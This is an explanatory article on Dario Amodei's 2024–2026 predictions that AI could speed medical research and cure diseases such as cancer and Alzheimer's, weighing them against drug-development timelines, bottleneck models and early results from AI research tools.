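# Dario Amodei's 2026 prediction that AI will speed research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease

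## What Amodei predicted, and how a drug is normally developed

Dario Amodei, a former biologist, is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models. On 15 August 2026 he wrote on the social network X that he thought it possible to cure most human disease with AI in about 5 to 10 years. He had been making versions of this prediction since 2024 and made two more before the end of 2026. All are based on the idea that AI systems better than the best human scientists could fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into a decade or less. Today a new medicine usually spends about ten years in human trials and official review, after several years in the laboratory, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market.

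### The August 2026 post

Amodei, who seldom posts on X, made the prediction there in reply to a critic. The investor Gavin Baker had complained on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei's warnings about AI were turning the public against it. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Baker urged him to present a more positive image of the technology. The first part of Amodei's reply is about regulation, and the second contains the sentence about disease. A Chinese article by 瓦砾村夫 (2026), *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, includes both parts in translation.

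In that second part, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Amodei denied that his messaging had been "disproportionately negative". As evidence he pointed to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he had written because he felt the industry had not painted an inspiring enough picture of what AI could do. He said that most of the essay answers doubts about AI in health and biology and explains why he thinks it is possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years, crazy as this sounds to ordinary people and to biologists. The figure that made the news was therefore Amodei's summary of an argument then almost two years old, and he did not present it as a new forecast or tie it to any new result.

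Some retellings left this out. The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) presented the sentence as a new prediction and added that AI would surpass conventional clinical studies and treatment, which Amodei did not claim in the post. The investors' news feed Webull gives his English words as "cure most human disease" and keeps the hedge that AI "could help". In the same item, Elon Musk says without a hedge that "AI will do it".

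Amodei sharply criticized promises of that kind. In the English text that Willison (2026) reproduces, he calls the line that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and adds that most people think it deceptive. He wrote that actually curing cancer would work instead. He accepted as the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*, published a week later, reports that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market, which supports this criticism. Amodei said Anthropic was quickly expanding its work in biology and medicine and hoped for "early glimmers" soon. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

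### The statements from 2024 to 2026

The essay behind the post, *Machines of Loving Grace*, dates from October 2024, and everything it predicts happens after the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI. He means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, operating laboratory equipment and telling human staff which experiments to run. It can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

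Amodei guesses that once such a system exists, major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast. He bases this estimate on the history of the field. Biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei also listed what he expected those years to bring. He thought cancer deaths and new cases might both fall by 95 percent or more, though he would not be surprised if some rare, difficult tumours persisted. He expected medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease, perhaps by fairly simple means once scientists understand its cause, but thought damage already done might be very hard to reverse. He was less specific about heart disease, predicting improved treatment. He guessed that most mental illness can probably be cured and that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. He warned that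 he had not used a rigorous method to make the list and that it would almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

The later statements are much shorter:

- **November 2025.** In an interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei said that AI working with the best scientists might raise the pace of medical progress tenfold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026) summarises the results he hoped for as treatments for most cancers, the prevention of Alzheimer's and a doubled lifespan.
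- **January 2026.** Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, repeated his definition of powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought it might arrive within one to two years.
- **June 2026.** In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he turned to drug regulators. Transformer quotes him expecting many treatments "that work really well out of the blue" and asking the authorities to prepare for them.
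- **September 2026.** A month after the X post he repeated in an article of his own that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, links the restatement to a discovery by Claude of a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes.
- **November 2026.** In a video for investors, released on 10 November, Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said they "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, sets beside this the letter to investors from Anthropic's seven founders, who wrote more cautiously of "potentially curing" such diseases.

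By November, then, the word "will" was Amodei's own, softened only by an "I think".

### Four claims and two clocks

These are different predictions. Research can speed up without curing anyone. A cure can become possible, because someone has found a treatment that works, years before doctors can prescribe it. Even after the drug reaches patients, the disease can remain common because the drug fails against some forms of it or because many people never get the drug. A disease becomes a relic only when all of these obstacles are gone.

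The disease that killed Amodei's father shows how long it can take to turn a discovery into a cure, and how long the disease can persist after that. In the August post, Amodei wrote that his father died of hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver, a few years before the release of sofosbuvir, a drug that he says cures 95 percent of patients. Scientists had identified the virus in 1989. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, approved sofosbuvir in December 2013. Nine years later, about 50 million people still had chronic hepatitis C, by the World Health Organization's estimate.

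The 2024 essay's central prediction is about the speed of research, while the August post is about what is possible. In June Amodei discussed the step from a working treatment to an approved one, and in November he spoke of diseases disappearing. The essay covers all the steps from faster research to the disappearance of disease. Amodei argued that medicines, once developed, generally get used, and he hoped that his friends' children would grow up hearing any mention of disease the way people now hear of scurvy or smallpox. But he gave separate arguments and doubts for each step, which the November sentence omits. Even if everything the essay predicted came true, some rare cancers would remain, and people who already had Alzheimer's might go on living with the damage. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) likewise notes that the essay set different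 goals for the four diseases.

The predicted periods also start at different times. In the essay, the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. Amodei thought in 2024 that this could happen as early as 2026, so he wrote that on an aggressive timeline the whole list could be achieved "7-12 years from now", which gives 2031 to 2036. Under his January 2026 estimate, powerful AI would arrive in early 2027 at the soonest, which would put the results between 2032 and 2037. If it arrived in early 2028, they would come between 2033 and 2038. The periods in the September and November versions, as reported, run from the day he made each prediction.

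| Statement | What it promises | When the clock starts | Years implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Arrival of powerful AI, 2026 at the earliest | 2031–2036 at the earliest |
| *60 Minutes*, November 2025 | Medical progress ten times as fast | When AI can work with top scientists | No fixed date |
| The same forecast with the January 2026 estimate | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Arrival of powerful AI, early 2027 to early 2028 | 2032–2038 |
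| Policy essay, June 2026 | Many very effective treatments reaching regulators | "Soon" | No fixed date |
| X post, August 2026 | Curing most human disease is possible | Unstated; powerful AI in the essay it sums up | 2031–2036 if counted from the post |
| Article, September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases | Publication | 2031–2036 |
| Investor video, November 2026 | Four diseases become relics | Release of the video | Before November 2036 |

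The dates agree fairly well, but only because Amodei expects powerful AI so soon. If it arrives in 2030 instead, the essay's forecast moves to 2035 to 2040. Someone who doubts that it will ever arrive can accept the essay's whole argument and still not expect the progress it describes. The November version doesn't depend on when or whether powerful AI arrives. It is the boldest prediction in the series and the easiest to check, since it will have come true or failed by the end of 2036.

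### From target to approved drug

Drug development starts with finding a target, which is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity a drug can change in a way that affects the disease. In an infection, the target can belong to the pathogen. Sofosbuvir, for instance, blocks the enzyme that the hepatitis C virus uses to copy its genes. This stage has no standard length because it depends on how well scientists understand the disease. Scientists working on hepatitis C had a virus to study, but Amodei concedes that researchers have had a very hard time working out what causes Alzheimer's.

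Once a target is chosen, chemists and biologists test large numbers of substances to find a few that act on it. They then repeatedly alter the best of these, looking for a version that is strong enough, gets to the right part of the body, stays there long enough and does little harm elsewhere. The version they settle on is the drug candidate. Before anyone gives it to a person, the developer tests it in cells and animals, mainly to learn which doses are poisonous and which organs they damage. All the work up to this point is called preclinical. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues, then at the drug company Eli Lilly, published a widely used model of the process. They allowed four and a half years from a chosen target to a candidate and one more year for the final preclinical safety tests, five and a half in all.

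Human trials normally have three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the candidate drug to a small group, typically 20 to 100 people, to see whether it is safe and how much of it the body tolerates. The volunteers are often healthy, but in cancer trials they are usually patients. In Phase II, up to several hundred people with the disease take the drug, and researchers look for the first signs of benefit. Phase III is meant to confirm the benefit in several hundred to several thousand patients, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or the best existing treatment. Before a trial begins, its designers set an endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge whether the drug works. In a cancer trial, this may be how long patients live. In the sofosbuvir trials, it was whether patients' blood was still free of the virus twelve weeks after treatment ended.

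If the trial results are good, the company applies to the FDA for approval. FDA staff review the trial data, the proposed label and the manufacturing. They usually aim to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for drugs with priority, but an application with problems that need fixing can take much longer.

In 2021, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, published a large count of how drug candidates fared from 2011 to 2020. The table combines its figures for human trials with the laboratory figures from Paul's model.

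| Stage | What happens | Typical length | Share that goes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target to candidate | Finding and improving a substance | 4.5 years | |
| Final preclinical tests | Safety in cells and animals | 1 year | |
| Phase I | Safety and dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | First signs of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Large confirming trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | The regulator decides | 1.3 years | 91% |

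The human stages take ten and a half years in total, and the whole path takes sixteen. Paul and colleagues assumed shorter trials and estimated thirteen and a half years for the whole path. Both totals exclude the time spent searching for the target.

The low overall success rate follows from the rates in the last column. Of 100 candidates that enter Phase I, about 52 go on to Phase II, 15 to Phase III and 9 to the regulator, which approves 8. The association's exact figure is 7.9 percent; other counts are somewhat higher, and people in the industry usually say one in ten. Phase II has by far the lowest success rate. It is also the first test of whether acting on the target helps sick people, so many of the failures there go back to the choice of target, made in the laboratory years earlier.

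AI could increase the number of drugs approved, the share that succeed, or the speed at which each is developed. If laboratories produced ten times as many good candidates and the trial system had room for them all, regulators might approve ten times as many drugs per year, but each drug would still take as long as before. If AI helped scientists choose better targets, more than 8 in 100 would get through, but none would arrive sooner. Developing each drug faster would require shortening the stages themselves, and even designing a candidate overnight would remove only four and a half of the sixteen years.

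Amodei's dates leave little time for a drug developed at the ordinary pace. A drug approved in November 2036, the end of the decade in the investor video, would at average speed have entered Phase I around May 2026, and its makers would have started work on its target around the end of 2020. For approval in August 2031, the early end of the range in the August post, human trials would have had to begin in early 2021. Some drugs have been developed faster. Chemists at the small company Pharmasset first made sofosbuvir in 2007, and it was an approved cure about six years later. Amodei points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months. But at the usual pace, most of the cures that patients could have by 2036 are substances that doctors are already giving to volunteers. Anything that AI has yet to discover would have to get through trials much faster than average.

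## The argument for a tenfold speed-up

All of Amodei's dates depend on research moving about ten times as fast as it does now. He has argued for that figure at length only in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where his reasoning starts from economics.

### Returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return on an input such as labour or machinery is how much more a business would produce if it had a little more of that input and everything else stayed the same. The return depends on what is scarce. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. He proposes treating intelligence the same way and asking how much being smarter would help with each task, how soon it would help, and what would run short if intelligence were plentiful.

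Amodei rejects the idea that a superior AI would solve every scientific problem within days, because experiments and hardware take time and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it just as implausible that data and social obstacles, which already limit the pace of research, would keep AI from adding much. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner, especially if they could also direct work in the real world.

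Amodei concedes that several things limit the speed of biological research. Cells grow and chemicals react at their own speed, so a laboratory procedure can take days or weeks, an animal experiment months and a human one years. Biologists have plenty of data but few measurements that separate one effect from the thousands of other things happening in a cell. The body's chemistry is so interconnected that it is very hard to change one part predictably. Human trials must also meet legal and administrative requirements, some of which he thinks are unnecessary.

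Many biologists have concluded from such limits that AI can analyse their data but can't give them better data. Amodei thinks they have the wrong kind of system in mind. Powerful AI, as he defines it, would be "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including inventing new ways to measure things. His argument depends heavily on this definition, because a system that only reads and writes would speed up a much smaller part of the work.

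### A few discoveries a year

Amodei estimates that biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are techniques for measuring living things broadly or changing them precisely. His main example is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes at a chosen place. He reaches his tenfold estimate by assuming that having many more talented researchers would multiply these discoveries, and that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

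His evidence is circumstantial. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries came years later than they could have. The successful projects were often small and unpromising at first, so a shortage of money does not seem to have held discoveries back. He also believes that most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, which would let many teams pursue different ones at once.

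These patterns have other explanations. Scientists who have made one great discovery attract the best students and equipment, which makes a second more likely. People remember the small projects that succeeded and forget the many that failed.

The CRISPR example also supports the argument less than Amodei suggests. He writes that biologists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. But in 1987 a Japanese team had found only an unexplained repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Researchers guessed its purpose around 2005, when they had enough sequenced viruses to compare it with. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked those viral sequences. An experiment published in 2007 confirmed that CRISPR protects bacteria from infection. Talent could most plausibly have shortened the five years between that experiment and the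 first work on CRISPR as an editing tool in 2012.

More research does not always produce more breakthroughs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI tools already in use. One study it cites found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. Another found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research grew faster on proteins whose structure was previously unknown. In the paper's own economic model, AI at first encourages companies to combine distant ideas. Under some conditions, though, further automation pushes them back to small improvements, because rivals overtake each new product too quickly for a risky project to be profitable. These findings don't test the virtual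 biologist, but they are a reason not to assume that ten times the output would bring ten times as many major discoveries.

If AI made major discoveries ten times as frequent, but they account for only half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require the rest of biology and medicine to speed up as well. That is more plausible for laboratory work, which uses the new techniques directly, than for trials that have to wait for patients to recover or die.

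### Why ten and not a hundred

Amodei doubts that AI could speed up research a hundredfold, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Scientists must also repeat the cycle of experiment and redesign a certain number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic alone. To make a century of progress in one year, they would have to get a great deal right on the first try, including animal experiments and the design of new laboratory equipment.

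Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would also be at least a hundredfold increase. So his doubt is about how much can happen in a single year. A year has time for only a few rounds of experiments, however many laboratories work in parallel, while ten years have time for many. Amodei describes a delay that intelligence can't remove, followed by a flow of results that could become very large. He expects AI to keep improving itself during this period, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other limits will increasingly hold science back.

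The large flow of discoveries depends on millions of AI researchers finding different useful work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second team adds almost nothing if it repeats the first team's work. Some work can't be divided at all. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. AI copies also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still expects automation to speed research up greatly, and thinks AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones. His main subject is research on AI itself, but the same question arises in biology. If Amodei is right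 that hundreds of independent discoveries are waiting, the first few hundred teams would have plenty to do, but it is less clear what the millionth would add.

### Speeding up part of a process

A formula from computer science, known as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of making one part of a process faster:

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The result is how many times faster the whole process runs.

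A hypothetical drug needs 4.5 years of preclinical work and 7.5 years of trials and review. The 7.5 years is the midpoint of the 7 to 8 years that Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives as the typical time for getting a drug candidate through the regulatory system. Preclinical work is 4.5 of the 12 years, so *p* is 0.375. If AI makes that work ten times faster, *s* is 10, and the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.625 + 0.0375), or about 1.5, which shortens the 12 years to about 8.

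| What changes | Preclinical work | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4.5 years | 7.5 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Preclinical work ten times faster | 0.45 | 7.5 | 7.95 | 1.5 |
| Preclinical work takes no time | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Trials and review take one year | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Preclinical work ten times faster, trials and review take one year | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 | 8.3 |

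One-year trials would therefore save more time than any speed-up in the laboratory. To make the whole path ten times faster, developers would have to finish in 1.2 years, with about nine months for trials and review, roughly as long as the COVID-19 vaccines took. The results are similar with the longer industry averages of 5.5 years before trials and 10.5 after they begin. Faster laboratories alone would speed up the path by a factor of 1.4, and adding one-year trials would raise that to about 10.

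For any single drug, the tenfold figure depends mostly on trials. Amodei assumes in the essay that a drug that works very well could take about one year from start to finish. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the drug-development writer Ruxandra Teslo disputes that better drugs would make trials that short.

### Time per drug and drugs per year

Even if trials take as long as they do now, more and better candidates would bring more new drugs per year. Suppose that laboratories send five times as many candidates into trials and that each is twice as likely to succeed. For every 100 candidates that enter trials now, 500 would enter, and 80 would reach the market instead of 8, giving patients ten times as many new drugs per year.

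The increase would come late, however. If powerful AI arrived at the start of 2027 and brought all these improvements at once, along with the tenfold gain in preclinical work, the first drugs it helped to create would reach patients at the end of 2034. Until then, approvals would continue at the old rate, since they would come from candidates chosen earlier. From 2027 to the end of 2036, patients would get about eight years of drugs at the old rate and two years at ten times that rate, or roughly 28 ordinary years' worth. If trials and review took one year, the increase would begin in mid-2028 and the decade would yield about 87 years' worth. If they took the industry's average of 10.5 years, the increase would not start before 2037.

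Of these three cases, only the one with one-year trials reaches Amodei's 50 to 100 years of progress within a decade. Counting drugs is a crude way to measure progress, because one cure can be worth more than twenty drugs that each add a few weeks of life.

The example also assumes that hospitals could handle the extra trials. If trials took as long as they do now, five times as many candidates would be in testing at any moment, requiring about five times as many patients and staff. Amodei warned of this problem in June, when he wrote that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload this system". Shorter trials would relieve much of the crowding, but developers would still have to recruit five times as many patients each year unless the trials also became smaller.

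### How much the slowest step matters

Many economists make a more general version of the same objection, arguing that however fast AI becomes at some parts of research, the parts it can't do will limit the overall speed. The economist Benjamin Jones built a model around Amodei's phrase about the returns to intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, some by machines and some by people. How strongly a weak task holds back the others can vary, but at the strength Jones considers typical, the tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law.

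He starts from the fact that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything this third pays for, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.5 times. Laboratories could then move the money they saved to the slow human tasks, which would add another factor of 1.5 and make progress 2.25 times as fast. In practice, much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI improved only half of it, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

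The results change greatly when AI also takes over work that people do now. The figures below follow from Jones's formula and assume an AI that is infinitely good at its tasks, so they are upper limits.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 36 |
| 90% | 225 |

Tenfold progress thus requires AI to do at least slightly more than half of what human researchers do now, however capable it is. If AI did 80 percent of that work, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

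The strength of bottlenecks is an empirical question. Jones cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated it in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found bottlenecks in all of them. That study compared teams of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also gives the example of his own field, economics, where a computer can finish in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast.

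Jones's model measures progress per dollar, which makes its estimate of the speed-up more generous than it may seem. A laboratory can spend its savings on more technicians, mice and trials to get more results each year, but it can't shorten the wait to see whether patients are alive after five years. The model is therefore better for estimating how many drugs are developed each year than how long each one takes.

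Biologists tend to start with how long experiments take. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there was no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. He was also doubtful about automating lab work. Robots can repeat a fixed sequence of movements, but much lab work requires small decisions based on faint signals, and no machine yet matches the dexterity of the human hand. This bears directly on Jones's percentages. Amodei's virtual biologist can work around the limits of robots by telling people what to do, but then the number of trained lab workers becomes a limit.

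Models of the whole economy disagree about how long such limits would last. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford's Charles Jones and his coauthor Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. They projected growth using a model based on the history of automation in the United States. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Most of the benefit arrives only after machines have taken over the last human tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models research on AI itself, finds a similar slowdown when some tasks still require people.

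On the other side, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research fields speed each other up and how higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. None of these models is about medicine. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks, and past growth can't settle that because AI may not follow past trends.

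*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, notes that inventors' share of the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. By one well-known estimate, keeping computer chips improving steadily takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If ideas are getting harder to find, ten times as many researchers would produce less than ten times the progress. That would weaken Amodei's case less than it might seem, because he expects millions of AI researchers. But newer research that EIG describes finds that companies get as many ideas per dollar as they used to, and that the problem is how the wider economy grows. In that case, even a large increase in new ideas might change less than expected.

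### Getting round the bottlenecks

Amodei accepts that other factors will limit what intelligence can do at first, but he argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would, over time, find ways round many of them. It could invent laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, or build instruments that collect the missing data. It could also choose better experiments, so that scientists need fewer rounds, and help to reorganise trials or make them less necessary. In terms of the formula, he argues that the share 1 − *p* need not stay as slow as it is now.

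This is a serious answer, because past breakthroughs in biology did that. CRISPR let biologists quickly change genes that they could previously alter only with great labour, if at all. But before anyone can trust a laboratory test in place of a trial, they have to check its predictions against what happens to patients, and today that information comes from trials, which are slow. Teslo describes this as a loop in which better AI needs more human data, and the trials that supply it are the slowest part. A workaround that takes eight years to validate would arrive too late to help much within a decade.

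Amodei is no less confident than before about the eventual outcome, but he allows for delay. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that discovering a cure, manufacturing it, getting it through regulation and delivering it to everyone are separate steps that each take time. He expected the whole process to be faster than anything the world has seen, but still to have limits.

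### What mathematics can and can't tell us

Mathematics has almost none of those limits. In 2026, AI solved some of the field's most famous open problems, which supports the first half of Amodei's argument. Those problems had gone unsolved for lack of intelligence, which AI could supply in large amounts.

But mathematicians can test their ideas without growing cells or recruiting patients. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so AI systems can try thousands of approaches at once, discard the failures with little effort and identify any that work. A biologist with a thousand promising ideas about a disease still has to test them in living things. Jones similarly argues that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development.

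If thinking takes up 99 percent of a mathematical project and AI does it a hundred times faster, the formula gives a speed-up of about 50 times for the whole project. The same hundredfold gain in preclinical work would make development of the twelve-year drug only 1.6 times faster. Some problems in biology resemble mathematics because scientists can check a computer's answer against measurements they already have. Predicting the shape of a protein was one, and AI has advanced furthest there.

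## Finding the causes of disease and designing molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists usually find the shape by experiment, such as scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein, which can take months or years. For half a century they also tried to calculate the shape from the order of the amino acids alone. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as an experiment could measure them. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Jumper has since left for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*.

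### Why protein folding suited AI

AlphaFold2 learned from a large and fairly clean set of examples. Since 1971 scientists have placed the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained the program. Each entry matches a sequence of amino acids to a measured shape. The answer also has a fixed form, a position in space for every atom, and researchers can check it. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP hand out sequences whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published, then score each prediction by how far it lies from the measurement.

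Few questions about disease are like this. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin. Doctors have prescribed this diabetes drug for decades, yet researchers are still unsure which molecule in the body it mainly acts on, and they disagree about why it works in only some patients. A 2011 study linked the response to a genetic variant, and the link held up in two groups of patients. A year later, a study of people at risk of diabetes found no such link. Another team then pooled five groups and concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. A model trained on these papers gets three different answers, and there is no archive of correct ones.

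The cause of a disease is even harder to identify. It might be one faulty gene or a chain of events over thirty years, or the disease might be several illnesses that doctors group under one name. To check a proposed cause, researchers usually have to change it in patients and see whether they get better.

The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has long warned against treating biology like engineering. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of the chip maker Intel, complained that drug companies lacked his industry's urgency. Lowe replied that medical research is different because people designed computer chips but have to discover how an evolved body works. He later called the mistake the "Andy Grove Fallacy". Amodei answered Lowe at an Anthropic event in June 2026, which Buntz (2026) describes in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*. Amodei basically agreed that biology is far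 more complex than chips. He expects AI to make sense of that complexity in a way earlier tools could not, but said he could not be confident of this.

So far, AI has helped at every stage of laboratory work, though to very different degrees.

| Stage | What the AI takes in | What it produces | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading data and literature | Papers, gene sequences, measurements of cells | Analyses and possible explanations | On hard questions, a right answer often doesn't repeat |
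| Proposing a target | Known links between genes, proteins and diseases | A list of molecules worth testing | It can't tell whether acting on the target will help patients |
| Designing a molecule | The target's structure and the properties wanted | Sequences for a laboratory to make | Some targets resist every design |
| Testing in cells and animals | Instrument readings, images, earlier results | Finished analyses and plans for the next experiment | Cells and animals set the pace, and people do much of the handling |

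### Reading data and literature

Some of a biologist's slowest work is analysing data that laboratories have already collected. A genome-wide association study, for example, compares the DNA of people with and without a trait to find variants that are more common in one group. Cleaning the data, ruling out false links and working out what each variant does can take months. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) reports that Biomni, a Stanford University system, did this in 20 minutes in an early trial. Biomni lets Claude use hundreds of biological databases and programs. It also analysed more than 450 files of readings from wearable devices in 35 minutes, a task its developers estimate would take a human expert three weeks.

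These times cover only the analysis, not the earlier work of recruiting volunteers and taking measurements. Biomni also needs help with some tasks. When its developers tried it on rare diseases that doctors had failed to diagnose, Claude's approach differed so much from a clinician's that the developers interviewed a specialist and wrote down steps for it to follow.

Iain Cheeseman's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses CRISPR to switch off thousands of genes across tens of millions of human cells, then photographs each cell. Switching off genes that do similar jobs causes similar damage, so software can group the genes. A single experiment can produce hundreds of groups, and Cheeseman used to spend hundreds of hours working out what the genes in each group had in common. A program built on Claude now suggests a shared function for each group, points out poorly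 studied genes and gives a level of confidence. Cheeseman says it consistently catches things he missed. In one case, Claude recognised a pathway that other AI models had treated as noise.

Such examples don't show how often the AI is wrong, so Anthropic created BioMysteryBench to measure this. It has 99 questions about real, messy data, with answers already known from another source. The questions included which gene an experimenter had switched off, which organ some cells came from, and which DNA samples belonged to someone's mother and father. Claude could install software and download databases, and only its final answer counted. Up to five human experts also tried each question. Of the 99 questions, 76 were solved by at least one expert and 23 by none.

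Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4 percent on the questions that people had solved and 23.5 percent on the 23 that they had not. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30 percent of those 23, or about seven. Each model tried every question five times, so Anthropic could measure how often a success repeated. The percentages below refer to questions that the model solved at least once.

| Model | Question set | Solved in 4 or 5 of 5 tries | Solved in only 1 or 2 |
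| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | People had solved | 86% | 9% |
| Opus 4.6 | No expert had solved | 44% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | People had solved | 75% | 9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No expert had solved | 22% | 56% |

This matters more in research than in a test, because researchers have no answer key. If a model finds the right explanation once in five tries, a laboratory may have to run experiments on several wrong ones before reaching it. The results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. A separate test from the drug companies Genentech and Roche gave similar results for the same generation of models. Opus 4.6 solved 81 percent of the test's 100 tasks and 69 percent of the hardest ones.

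All these questions had answers that someone could establish in advance. Identifying which gene an experimenter switched off takes skill with data, but it does not show that a model can find the cause of a disease nobody understands.

### Proposing a target

Researchers often begin the search for a target by switching off candidate genes in cells and watching what happens. One such experiment can cost $20,000 or more, so laboratories that cannot afford to test every gene choose a few hundred. Traditionally, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers pick genes they remember or have read about, which favours genes that scientists have already studied.

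The Lundberg laboratory at Stanford mapped the molecules in a cell and the connections between them, including which proteins bind together and which molecules have similar structures. Claude searches the map for genes that might affect a given process. The laboratory chose to test this on primary cilia, antenna-like structures on cells, because too little research exists on them for Claude to recall the answer. Human experts and Claude would each list the genes they expected to matter, and the team would then switch off each gene in the genome to see whose list was better. There were no results yet when Anthropic described the experiment in January 2026.

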